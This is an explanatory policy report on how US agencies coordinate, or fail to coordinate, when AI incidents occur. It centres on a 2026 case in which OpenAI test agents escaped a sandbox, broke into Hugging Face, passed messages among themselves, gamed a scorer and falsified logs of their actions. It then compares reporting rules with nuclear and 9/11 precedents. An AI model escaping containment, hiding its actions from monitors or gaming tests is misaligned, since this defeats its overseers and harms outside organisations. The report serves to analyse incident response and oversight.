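# Coordination failures between government agencies in responding to AI incidents

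## What counts as an AI incident and which agencies respond

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or acts outside what its operator authorised. Responding to one requires evidence of what the system did, people who understand it, and the legal power to make someone act. In the United States, these are spread across about ten federal bodies, the state governments and a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models). A coordination failure occurs when government has the means to respond to an incident but its agencies do not combine them in time.

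Such incidents have already happened. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed escapes from test environments during the summer of 2026, in which their models hacked real organisations. One victim was Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

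In a simple hypothetical case, a developer gives an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act on its own) a hacking exercise inside a test network that is meant to be sealed. The agent finds a gap, and by evening it is inside the servers of a software firm that has never heard of the test. Five organizations now have information or powers relevant to the intrusion. The firm's security staff see strange logins but have no reason to suspect an AI agent. The developer's engineers have the logs that would explain those logins, and they can stop the agent with one command if they notice what it is doing. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects national security systems, may know from their own tests how capable such a model is at hacking. The FBI can investigate the break-in as a crime, and the Commerce Department can restrict who may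 use the model.

### Control incidents, near-misses and cyber incidents

The most exact federal definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. The NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued it in October 2026. CISA helps civilian agencies and critical infrastructure defend their systems. NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, contributed through CAISI, its AI testing centre.

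The agencies define a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an outside attacker instructed, and in doing so breach limits the operator had set. These limits may be explicit or implied, and they define the task or keep humans in charge. The definition does not require harm to an outsider, so an agent that never leaves its developer's own network can still cause a control incident. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, an agent might find a working password for an outside network but lose it to a routine reset before using it. The agencies ask each company to set its own severity scores, so two developers can currently grade the same event differently. They list severity scoring as an area for future work.

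The guidance uses the term "SI control incident". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), the order directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". CAISI has therefore become CAISSI in federal documents. Below, "AI" refers to the same systems.

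A few cases show where the lines fall:

| Event | AI incident? | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test agent leaves its sandbox and breaks into an outside firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs an agent to shut down a hospital's computers | Yes | No: a person instructed it | Yes |
| Text planted on a web page hijacks an agent, which leaks its operator's files | Yes | No: an attacker instructed it | Yes |
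| An agent makes payments nobody approved, from an account it may use | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model | Not until the model does harm | No | Yes |

The agencies say the last two columns differ because an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system, or the information on it, is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as in the top row. But a control incident could also leave every computer uncompromised, for example if AI agents misused physical machinery, contacted outsiders without permission or moved money.

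This matters because reporting duties for cyber incidents generally fall on the organisation whose systems were attacked. In the example above, that is the software firm, which can report an intrusion but not an AI incident, because it does not know that one has occurred. The developer knows, or could find out, but its own systems may be intact, so a duty tied to compromised systems may not apply to it.

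The size of the gap depends on how the definition is worded. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident that the three agencies quote also covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable-use policies, and a lawyer could argue that many control incidents meet it. That argument would be harder to make for unapproved payments from a permitted account. A company that would rather not report has some room to conclude that it doesn't have to.

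NIST staff had classified incidents in a similar way a few months earlier, starting from harm. The White House's AI Action Plan had assigned NIST to add AI to the standards that incident-response teams follow. In *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a May workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) distinguished attacks on AI systems, such as model theft, from cases in which an AI system's misuse or malfunction hurts someone, and planned separate guidance for each. The second group includes a person getting a model's help with a bioweapon and a chatbot encouraging self-harm. Both are AI incidents but not control incidents, so the October practices cover only some of the incidents included in the May slides.

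### The division of work in the June 2026 order

President Trump assigned part of the federal work on AI security in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order's two main projects are classified testing and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for the testing, which they had 60 days to design. They assess how well models can attack computer systems and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director (the president's adviser on cybersecurity), the president's science adviser and CISA's director, among others. Commerce is only consulted, through the head of NIST. A developer that chooses to take part can give the government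 access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

The Treasury had 30 days to form the clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and infrastructure operators join it voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the participants' software scans, confirm the flaws they find and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. CISA had to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems and help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

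The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. This suits cases like the criminal in the table's second row better than control incidents, in which nobody told the agent to break in. In a control incident, a prosecutor would have to look for a crime in what the developer did or failed to do.

The order gives no agency the job of receiving incident reports, leading the response to an incident under way or telling a developer to shut a model down. The testing process also has gaps. Analysts at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, asked in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or while the testers and the developer still disagree about a fix. Since the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the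 model anyway, though it would risk legal and financial retaliation.

### The stages of a response and who holds each piece

The October practices describe an incident from the company's side in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Notifying the government is the ninth of the ten practices, listed after restarting AI agents, although the agencies ask companies to apply all ten throughout. A government usually learns of an incident from somebody else, so it needs a different sequence: detect, notify, assess, decide, contain, recover and review.

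Companies detect AI incidents. Johnson reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, because there is too much data for people to read. But a victim may notice an incident before the company does, so NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to give outsiders a way to contact them.

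Notifying a federal agency of an AI incident is voluntary under the October practices, though *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force has told developers to report incidents. The FBI is also trying to streamline reporting of intrusions in general through an effort called Countershift, according to its director, Kash Patel, quoted in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026). California, New York and the European Union have put AI incident reporting into law. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergency preparedness, objects that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

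To assess an incident, responders have to establish what the agent did, whether anyone directed it and what else the same model could do. The developer has the logs, the NSA and CAISI have expertise in testing, and the FBI can obtain evidence by warrant. The hardest question to answer in the first hours is probably whether anyone directed the agent. The answer also determines whether the incident is a control incident or an attack, and so which agency has the better claim to the case.

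Who should then decide what to do, and accept the consequences, remains in dispute. The newest candidate is the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its stated job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, though *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as leading it with him. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI's rapid development (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its advice is therefore due in mid-February 2027. A month after the group's launch, CISA was missing from the public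 discussion of it (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

Containment means stopping the incident from spreading, by shutting the model down or cutting its access. The developer can do this fastest, and the government's tools are less direct. The Brennan Center reported that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over contract terms, a step that a federal judge found to be an unconstitutional abuse of power. Both tools restrict who may use or buy a model, so they are poorly suited to containing an agent that has escaped from its developer's own test and doesn't depend on customers.

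Recovery involves repairs at the victim organization, which CISA can help with, and the developer's decision to restart its agents. Under the October practices, executives should take part in that decision once they know the risks. Anthropic and OpenAI have relied on small nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research for review. Critics say they rely on these groups too heavily and ask why the companies do not bring in established incident-response firms.

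| Body | What it holds | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | Testing expertise, incident-response standards; no enforcement powers | Assess, review |
| NSA (Pentagon) | Classified tests, designation of covered frontier models, foreign intelligence | Detect, assess |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Binding directives to civilian agencies, contacts with infrastructure operators | Notify, contain, recover |
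| FBI (Justice) | Criminal investigation, search warrants | Notify, assess |
| Treasury | The vulnerability clearinghouse, a share in the classified tests, knowledge of banks | Assess, recover |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | Export controls on access to models | Contain |
| National Cyber Director (White House) | Advice to the president, a consultative role in both June projects | Decide |
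| Pentagon | Defence of its own networks, contracts with developers | Contain, recover |
| FTC | Investigation of unfair or deceptive business practices | Review |
| States | Reporting laws in California and New York, attorneys general who can sue | Notify, review |
| Super Intelligence Force (White House) | A direct line to the president and the chief of staff | Decide |

Britain spreads the work over fewer bodies. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and advises ministers but cannot compel developers to act. The Cabinet Office runs the central crisis system, which has a lead ministry for each kind of emergency. The European Union divides the work between levels of government. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the products that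 other companies build on those models. Emergency services are also national. One malfunction can therefore begin as two cases, one with the AI Office and one with a national authority.

### Coordination failure and lack of means

A bad response counts as a coordination failure if, with the same staff, laws and technology, it would have gone better had each agency known what the others knew and been able to call on their powers. For example, the software firm might call the FBI while the developer calls CAISI, and three days might pass before anyone connects the two reports. Other responses fail because agencies lack the means to act. Perhaps no agency had ever tested the model because its developer declined the voluntary process, or CISA, which has lost a third of its staff, had nobody to send. Better information sharing would not have fixed either problem.

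Companies complicate the test because they control the logs and the ability to shut the system down. If a developer reports an incident to one agency and that agency doesn't pass the report on, the failure is one of coordination. If the developer tells no one because there is no rule or channel for reporting, the government lacks a mechanism it needs.

Whether a referral arrives "in time" also depends on the speed of the incident. According to Zurier, CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that AI attack tools let intruders work faster and hit more organisations, though their techniques are unchanged. A referral that takes a day may be quick enough when a person is carrying out the intrusion, but useless when an AI agent can move between networks within the hour.

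It can be hard to tell whether a real case is a coordination failure. In June, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Anthropic's models, apparently acting on another company's tip about a way round their safeguards. The bureau's parent department, Commerce, had the legal power to act, while the Treasury, the NSA and CISA were assigned to test such models. This looks like a failure to coordinate, but the order assigning the tests was ten days old, and the three agencies had until 1 August to design them.

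## How news of an AI incident reaches government

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. The FBI seems to have been the first agency to hear about it, from Hugging Face, which knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. OpenAI's logs showed that the agents were its own, but nobody had found that evidence yet. The two companies did not compare evidence until a week after the intrusion had ended.

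### Warnings inside OpenAI

The break-in grew out of ExploitGym, a test that scores models on finding and using flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, a set of virtual computers with no intended route to the internet, and switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the activity. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, joined in. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dated the main events:

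| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal team, which also sees agents leaving each other messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test run | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of a shared software server | OpenAI's responders and, from 6 July, JFrog, which makes the server's software |
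| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests; agents are back on the internet within a day | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack touched its data | Neither company sees the connection |
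| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags misuse of credentials on OpenAI's own network; staff start stopping the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, and tells the company | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

Each early warning reached people who saw only part of the problem. The on-call staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. They treated the outage as a security fault. Staff withdrew the exposed credentials, closed the known flaw and rebuilt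 the server. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' messages, but the agents built another message board soon after the tests restarted.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It plans to introduce severity levels that require staff to escalate, and to name who is responsible for decisions such as pausing a test. Staff will get an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it, according to *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026). The published outline of the new process mentions notifying affected parties but not government.

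The two companies made the connection almost by accident. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins because its investigators had seen the intruder take them. Its evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server.

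### Who told which agency

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agency was probably the FBI. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' conduct only after the FBI had been notified. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats the claim. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with it, since its staff did not get the alert that led them to the agents until 19 July.

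The FBI would therefore have received a complaint against an unknown attacker. CyberScoop reported that Hugging Face could not say which model was behind the agents, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available one without any. Nothing in that description suggested a developer's test, so an investigator would reasonably have looked for a criminal. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment a week later, so it is not known whether the bureau had passed the case to another agency or contacted OpenAI.

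It is also unclear whom OpenAI told in government. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) mentioned Hugging Face, its own board's safety committee and the maker of the flawed software, but no agency. The technical report's account of the response doesn't mention one either. OpenAI may still have contacted one. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* cites a White House official who told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, but it does not specify when or by whom. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in Washington on 28 July and was expected to meet officials from the White House, the Treasury and Commerce. No public account shows CISA, the NSA or CAISI receiving a report in July, although they had the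 most relevant expertise.

Outside researchers learned more about the agents than about how OpenAI had handled them. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They read messages from the board and used AI agents to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible as set, and had looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

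OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and could cut non-public information from the text. METR wrote that, except where noted, these cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so outsiders have not checked when managers learned of the incident or whom they called.

### The reporting rules, applied to July

Several governments have written reporting duties for AI developers, and Congress has written one for cyberattacks. The last column of the table below gives the deadline for reporting the July case under each rule. The deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, except the cyberattack deadline, which runs from the 19 July alert.

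| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | July case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority if life is in danger | 4 August, if the law applied |
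| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | 23 July, had it been in force and applied |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (original start date August 2026) | Death, serious harm, disrupted infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights, caused by a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | No report |
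| EU code of practice (signatories only) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 2 for infrastructure | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 25 July, if GPT-5.6 Sol's part counted |
| Federal practices of October 2026 (voluntary) | Control incidents, depending on severity | None binding | Federal government | No fixed date |
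| CIRCIA, the federal cyber reporting law (needs a final rule) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical-infrastructure company | 72 hours; 24 after paying a ransom | CISA | 22 July for OpenAI, if covered |

SB 53 was the only American AI law in the table in force at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the law's reporting triggers, which include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the two reporting deadlines as 15 days and 24 hours.

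The report can be short. Under the text reproduced by CounselStack, it covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can file one too. The law also covers models that are never sold. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

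The break-in hurt nobody physically, and Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover it. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and State Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen the law.

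A lawyer could still argue that one of the statute's triggers applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated they had succeeded in places. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the exception for deception tests arguably would not apply. But the falsification was small in scale and aimed at a test scorer, so it would be hard to show that it raised catastrophic risk.

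New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a faster report, but the RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law would necessarily have required a report of the July case. If New York interprets "critical safety incident" as narrowly as California does, a similar case would not trigger the 72-hour deadline.

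The European Union has two separate reporting duties. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids, and was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The proposal left Article 73's date unchanged, but the duty would have little effect until those rules applied. The July incident happened too early for Article 73 to apply, and it involved no high-risk system.

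Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a different duty, to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets the deadline in days. However, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the European rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach. In that case, OpenAI could have reported only GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part.

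CIRCIA might have produced the earliest compulsory report. Congress passed it in 2022, but companies have no duty to report until CISA's final rule takes effect, and in May 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions still described the deadlines as proposed. Cyber rules usually bind only the organisation attacked, but in July the agents also attacked OpenAI. They read 956 stored secrets on its network, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If the rule had been in force and CISA had counted the server compromise of 5 July as substantial, the agency would have received a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

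The October federal practices, written by NIST, NSA and CISA, could have applied even earlier, to the unauthorised internet access in May. That access fits their definition of a control incident, which doesn't require an outside victim. The practices start with limiting what agents can reach and preparing staff, including through drills that cover reporting. Companies should then monitor for unexpected activity, check that the monitors work, preserve evidence and shut down unwanted activity. Before restarting agents, they should verify that their containment holds. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

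On 20 July, none of the American rules in the table clearly required OpenAI to tell any agency about the incident. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement but could not say who was responsible.

### How nuclear plants report

Nuclear plants have a much simpler system. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a rule, section 50.72 of its regulations, that requires every nuclear power plant to report incidents by telephone to a single operations centre, which is staffed day and night. A plant must call within an hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of events such as the sudden automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and within eight hours of others, such as finding that a main safety barrier has seriously degraded. The four-hour limit also applies to any safety matter that the plant plans to announce in a news release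 or has reported to another agency. Under a similar clause for AI, Hugging Face would also have had to call the AI regulator when it reported to law enforcement.

The system works largely because the caller has little to decide. The rule lists the events to report, and emergencies fall into four classes, from an "unusual event" up to a "general emergency". A night-shift supervisor compares the instrument readings with the list and calls the NRC if they match, whether or not anyone knows the cause. If the plant later finds that the event did not meet the criteria, it can retract the report. The NRC can also check on plants, because it licenses each one and stations inspectors there. A plant that conceals an event risks a fine or the loss of its licence.

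OpenAI's on-call staff had no such list on 27 June and had to judge for themselves whether an alert mattered. The October practices would give such staff something to consult, but each company writes its own version.

A common list looks feasible for at least some events, such as "an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to block it" or "an agent obtained administrator rights that nobody gave it". Logs can show both, and both had happened at OpenAI by early July. However, a list would miss new kinds of behaviour, such as the message board. Nuclear regulators have had decades to settle their categories, and the physics of the machines they regulate changes little.

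Licensing is harder to copy. Frontier AI developers need no federal licence, and no federal inspectors work at their sites as NRC inspectors do at nuclear plants. A reporting centre for AI would also need thresholds high enough to keep the number of reports manageable. The United States has fewer than a hundred power reactors, whereas METR reported that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym experiments alone.

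### Noise and legal exposure

The companies could fix part of this by agreement, without a regulator. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, argues that the organisations responsible lacked a shared procedure for disclosure. Simon works at Microsoft Security, and previously studied how people communicate in disasters and helped build a procedure that let two countries coordinate their use of social media in a shared emergency. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, and a standard notice listing the servers and accounts seen in the attack might have connected their cases three days sooner.

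Simon's paper also covers an earlier case, in which OpenAI agents doing web research made about 17,000 edits to a dormant German programming wiki from May onwards. The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, reconstructed what the agents had done. Outsiders who discover something like this have no obvious place to report it. California's emergency office takes reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents.

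Critics of early reporting say it would give officials too many reports of little use. Many first reports would be incomplete. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models had been after the test's solutions, but METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand the scorer. A week after its first statement, OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The number of reports could also be large. According to California's complaint, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, and it had made only 27 of those incidents public.

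Even the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC in 2018 to drop the calls about events that are not emergencies. Still, a staffed office could handle 80 reports from one company, and could spot a pattern that the company's own shifts had missed. Thousands of reports from across the AI industry, which some researchers think possible, would be much harder to handle.

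Legal exposure is probably the stronger deterrent, given what happened after July. Otto reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August asking for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena later that month. In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He accused OpenAI of withholding important details and demanded internal communications by 1 October (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

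California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The state is asking for court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures after the July incident that some of its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified. METR had foreseen this kind of effect, and wrote that it was aware while drafting its report that the report might discourage developers from inviting researchers in.

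The suit also accuses OpenAI of telling investigators too little. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as mostly public material, blog posts and redacted messages. None of these inquiries is based on an incident-reporting law, so the FTC, the Senate and the states each have to demand the records months later, by which time the company has lawyers advising it on what to hand over.

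Legislators can make reporting less risky by limiting what officials may do with a report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, according to the forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. CIRCIA goes further and bars governments from basing enforcement action on information obtained solely through a report to CISA. Guidance can't create such protections, so a developer that follows the October practices has only those in existing law.

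## Why what one agency knows does not reach another

A report to one agency helps the others only if somebody passes it on. The FBI has not said whether it passed on the complaint it apparently received from Hugging Face in July. Investigators have traced some earlier failures to four main causes. The law may forbid an official to share a fact, or the official may wrongly think it does. The fact may be classified, and the person who needs it may lack clearance. The official may not realise that anyone else would care about it. Some officials know that a fact matters but keep quiet because they fear the consequences.

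### Two hijackers the CIA had already noticed

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi helped hijack the airliner that hit the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report on the attacks, traces what the CIA and the FBI knew about the two men.

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Mihdhar, who it knew held an American visa, to a gathering of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, then lost his trail in Bangkok. In March a cable reported that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on 15 January. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable, but none acted on it. The CIA did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist, which could have alerted embassies and border posts.

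A year later, both agencies were investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship attacked in Yemen. An informant they shared was 90% certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, a Bin Ladin aide who had helped direct the bombing. This meant that Mihdhar had been with a Cole plotter. The FBI agent working with the informant didn't speak his languages, and the CIA officer, a friend of the agent, usually did not translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that the agent could not see. The officer later did not remember it, and the Commission thought he might not have understood its significance.

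In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", went back to the old cables because he wondered where al Qaeda would strike next. He saw the visa and the flight to Los Angeles, and concluded that "something bad was definitely up". But he was thinking about Southeast Asia, and he did not check whether the men were in the United States or raise the possibility with his FBI counterpart.

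On 11 June, officials from both agencies met the FBI's Cole investigators in New York. "Jane", an FBI analyst, showed the investigators three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs. The investigators asked why the photographs had been taken and why the people in them were being followed. Jane had read NSA reports that linked Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but she did not mention them because they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without the Justice Department's permission. "Dave", a CIA analyst, knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad, but nobody asked him directly and he did not volunteer the information. Jane had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers, but he later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

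Mihdhar got a new visa two days after the meeting, and flew to New York on 4 July.

The FBI put the facts together in late August, largely by luck. John had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA, to reread the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight. The next day the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. Both men were on the watchlist by 24 August. Four days later Jane sent the FBI's New York office a request to find Mihdhar, but she marked it "routine", which gave the office 30 days. The office assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form, and on 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles.

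The Commission believed a bigger and better search might have found the two men, who were using their real names, though investigators would also have needed luck. The government could then have held both on immigration charges or as witnesses in the Cole case.

### How officials misread "the wall"

One of the Cole investigators read Jane's request and wanted to join the search. She told him he could not, because he was a criminal investigator and this was an intelligence case. She also thought he had to destroy his copy of the request. He replied angrily that someday someone would die.

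The rule Jane had in mind was known as "the wall". It grew out of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which lets a special court approve surveillance of foreign agents without the evidence of a crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Courts took the law to mean that the main purpose of the surveillance had to be gathering intelligence, so that prosecutors could not use it to avoid getting an ordinary warrant. After the 1994 prosecution of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, Justice Department lawyers worried that a judge might find that prosecutors had been too closely involved in the surveillance. In 1995 the Attorney General, Janet Reno, issued procedures that required intelligence to be shared with prosecutors and regulated how this was done.

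Officials almost immediately misread the procedures for sharing FBI intelligence with prosecutors. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* (2004), a Justice Department office made itself the only channel to prosecutors, although the procedures had not given it that role. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to the surveillance court if it lost control over what reached prosecutors. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that sharing too much could end a career. Agents came to believe that they could not share any material gathered under the court's warrants with colleagues on criminal cases, even on the same squad. Eventually many believed that they could not share any intelligence with those colleagues. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 all found that people were not sharing what they were allowed to share, but the belief persisted.

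No rule barred sharing information about Mihdhar with criminal investigators. Their existing investigation of the Cole bombing already covered him, and the NSA had agreed that they could have its information. Barbara Grewe, a lawyer on the Commission's staff, examined the wider question in a study that FAS, a science-policy group, summarised after its declassification. She found that "there was no legal reason" for the failures to share information in the summer of 2001, and that the 1995 procedures, which Attorney General John Ashcroft had blamed in his testimony, did not apply to information from the CIA and the NSA.

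Some national-security lawyers think this account puts too little blame on the surveillance court. They argue that the court had written some of the separation into its own orders, and that officials had good reason to fear breaking them. That helps to explain the officials' caution, but it doesn't justify keeping an experienced investigator out of the search. Jane asked the FBI's lawyers for a ruling, and they gave her the wrong answer. A clearer law would have helped her little without a lawyer who knew the facts of the case and could answer correctly that day.

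### Secret warnings and unrecognised clues

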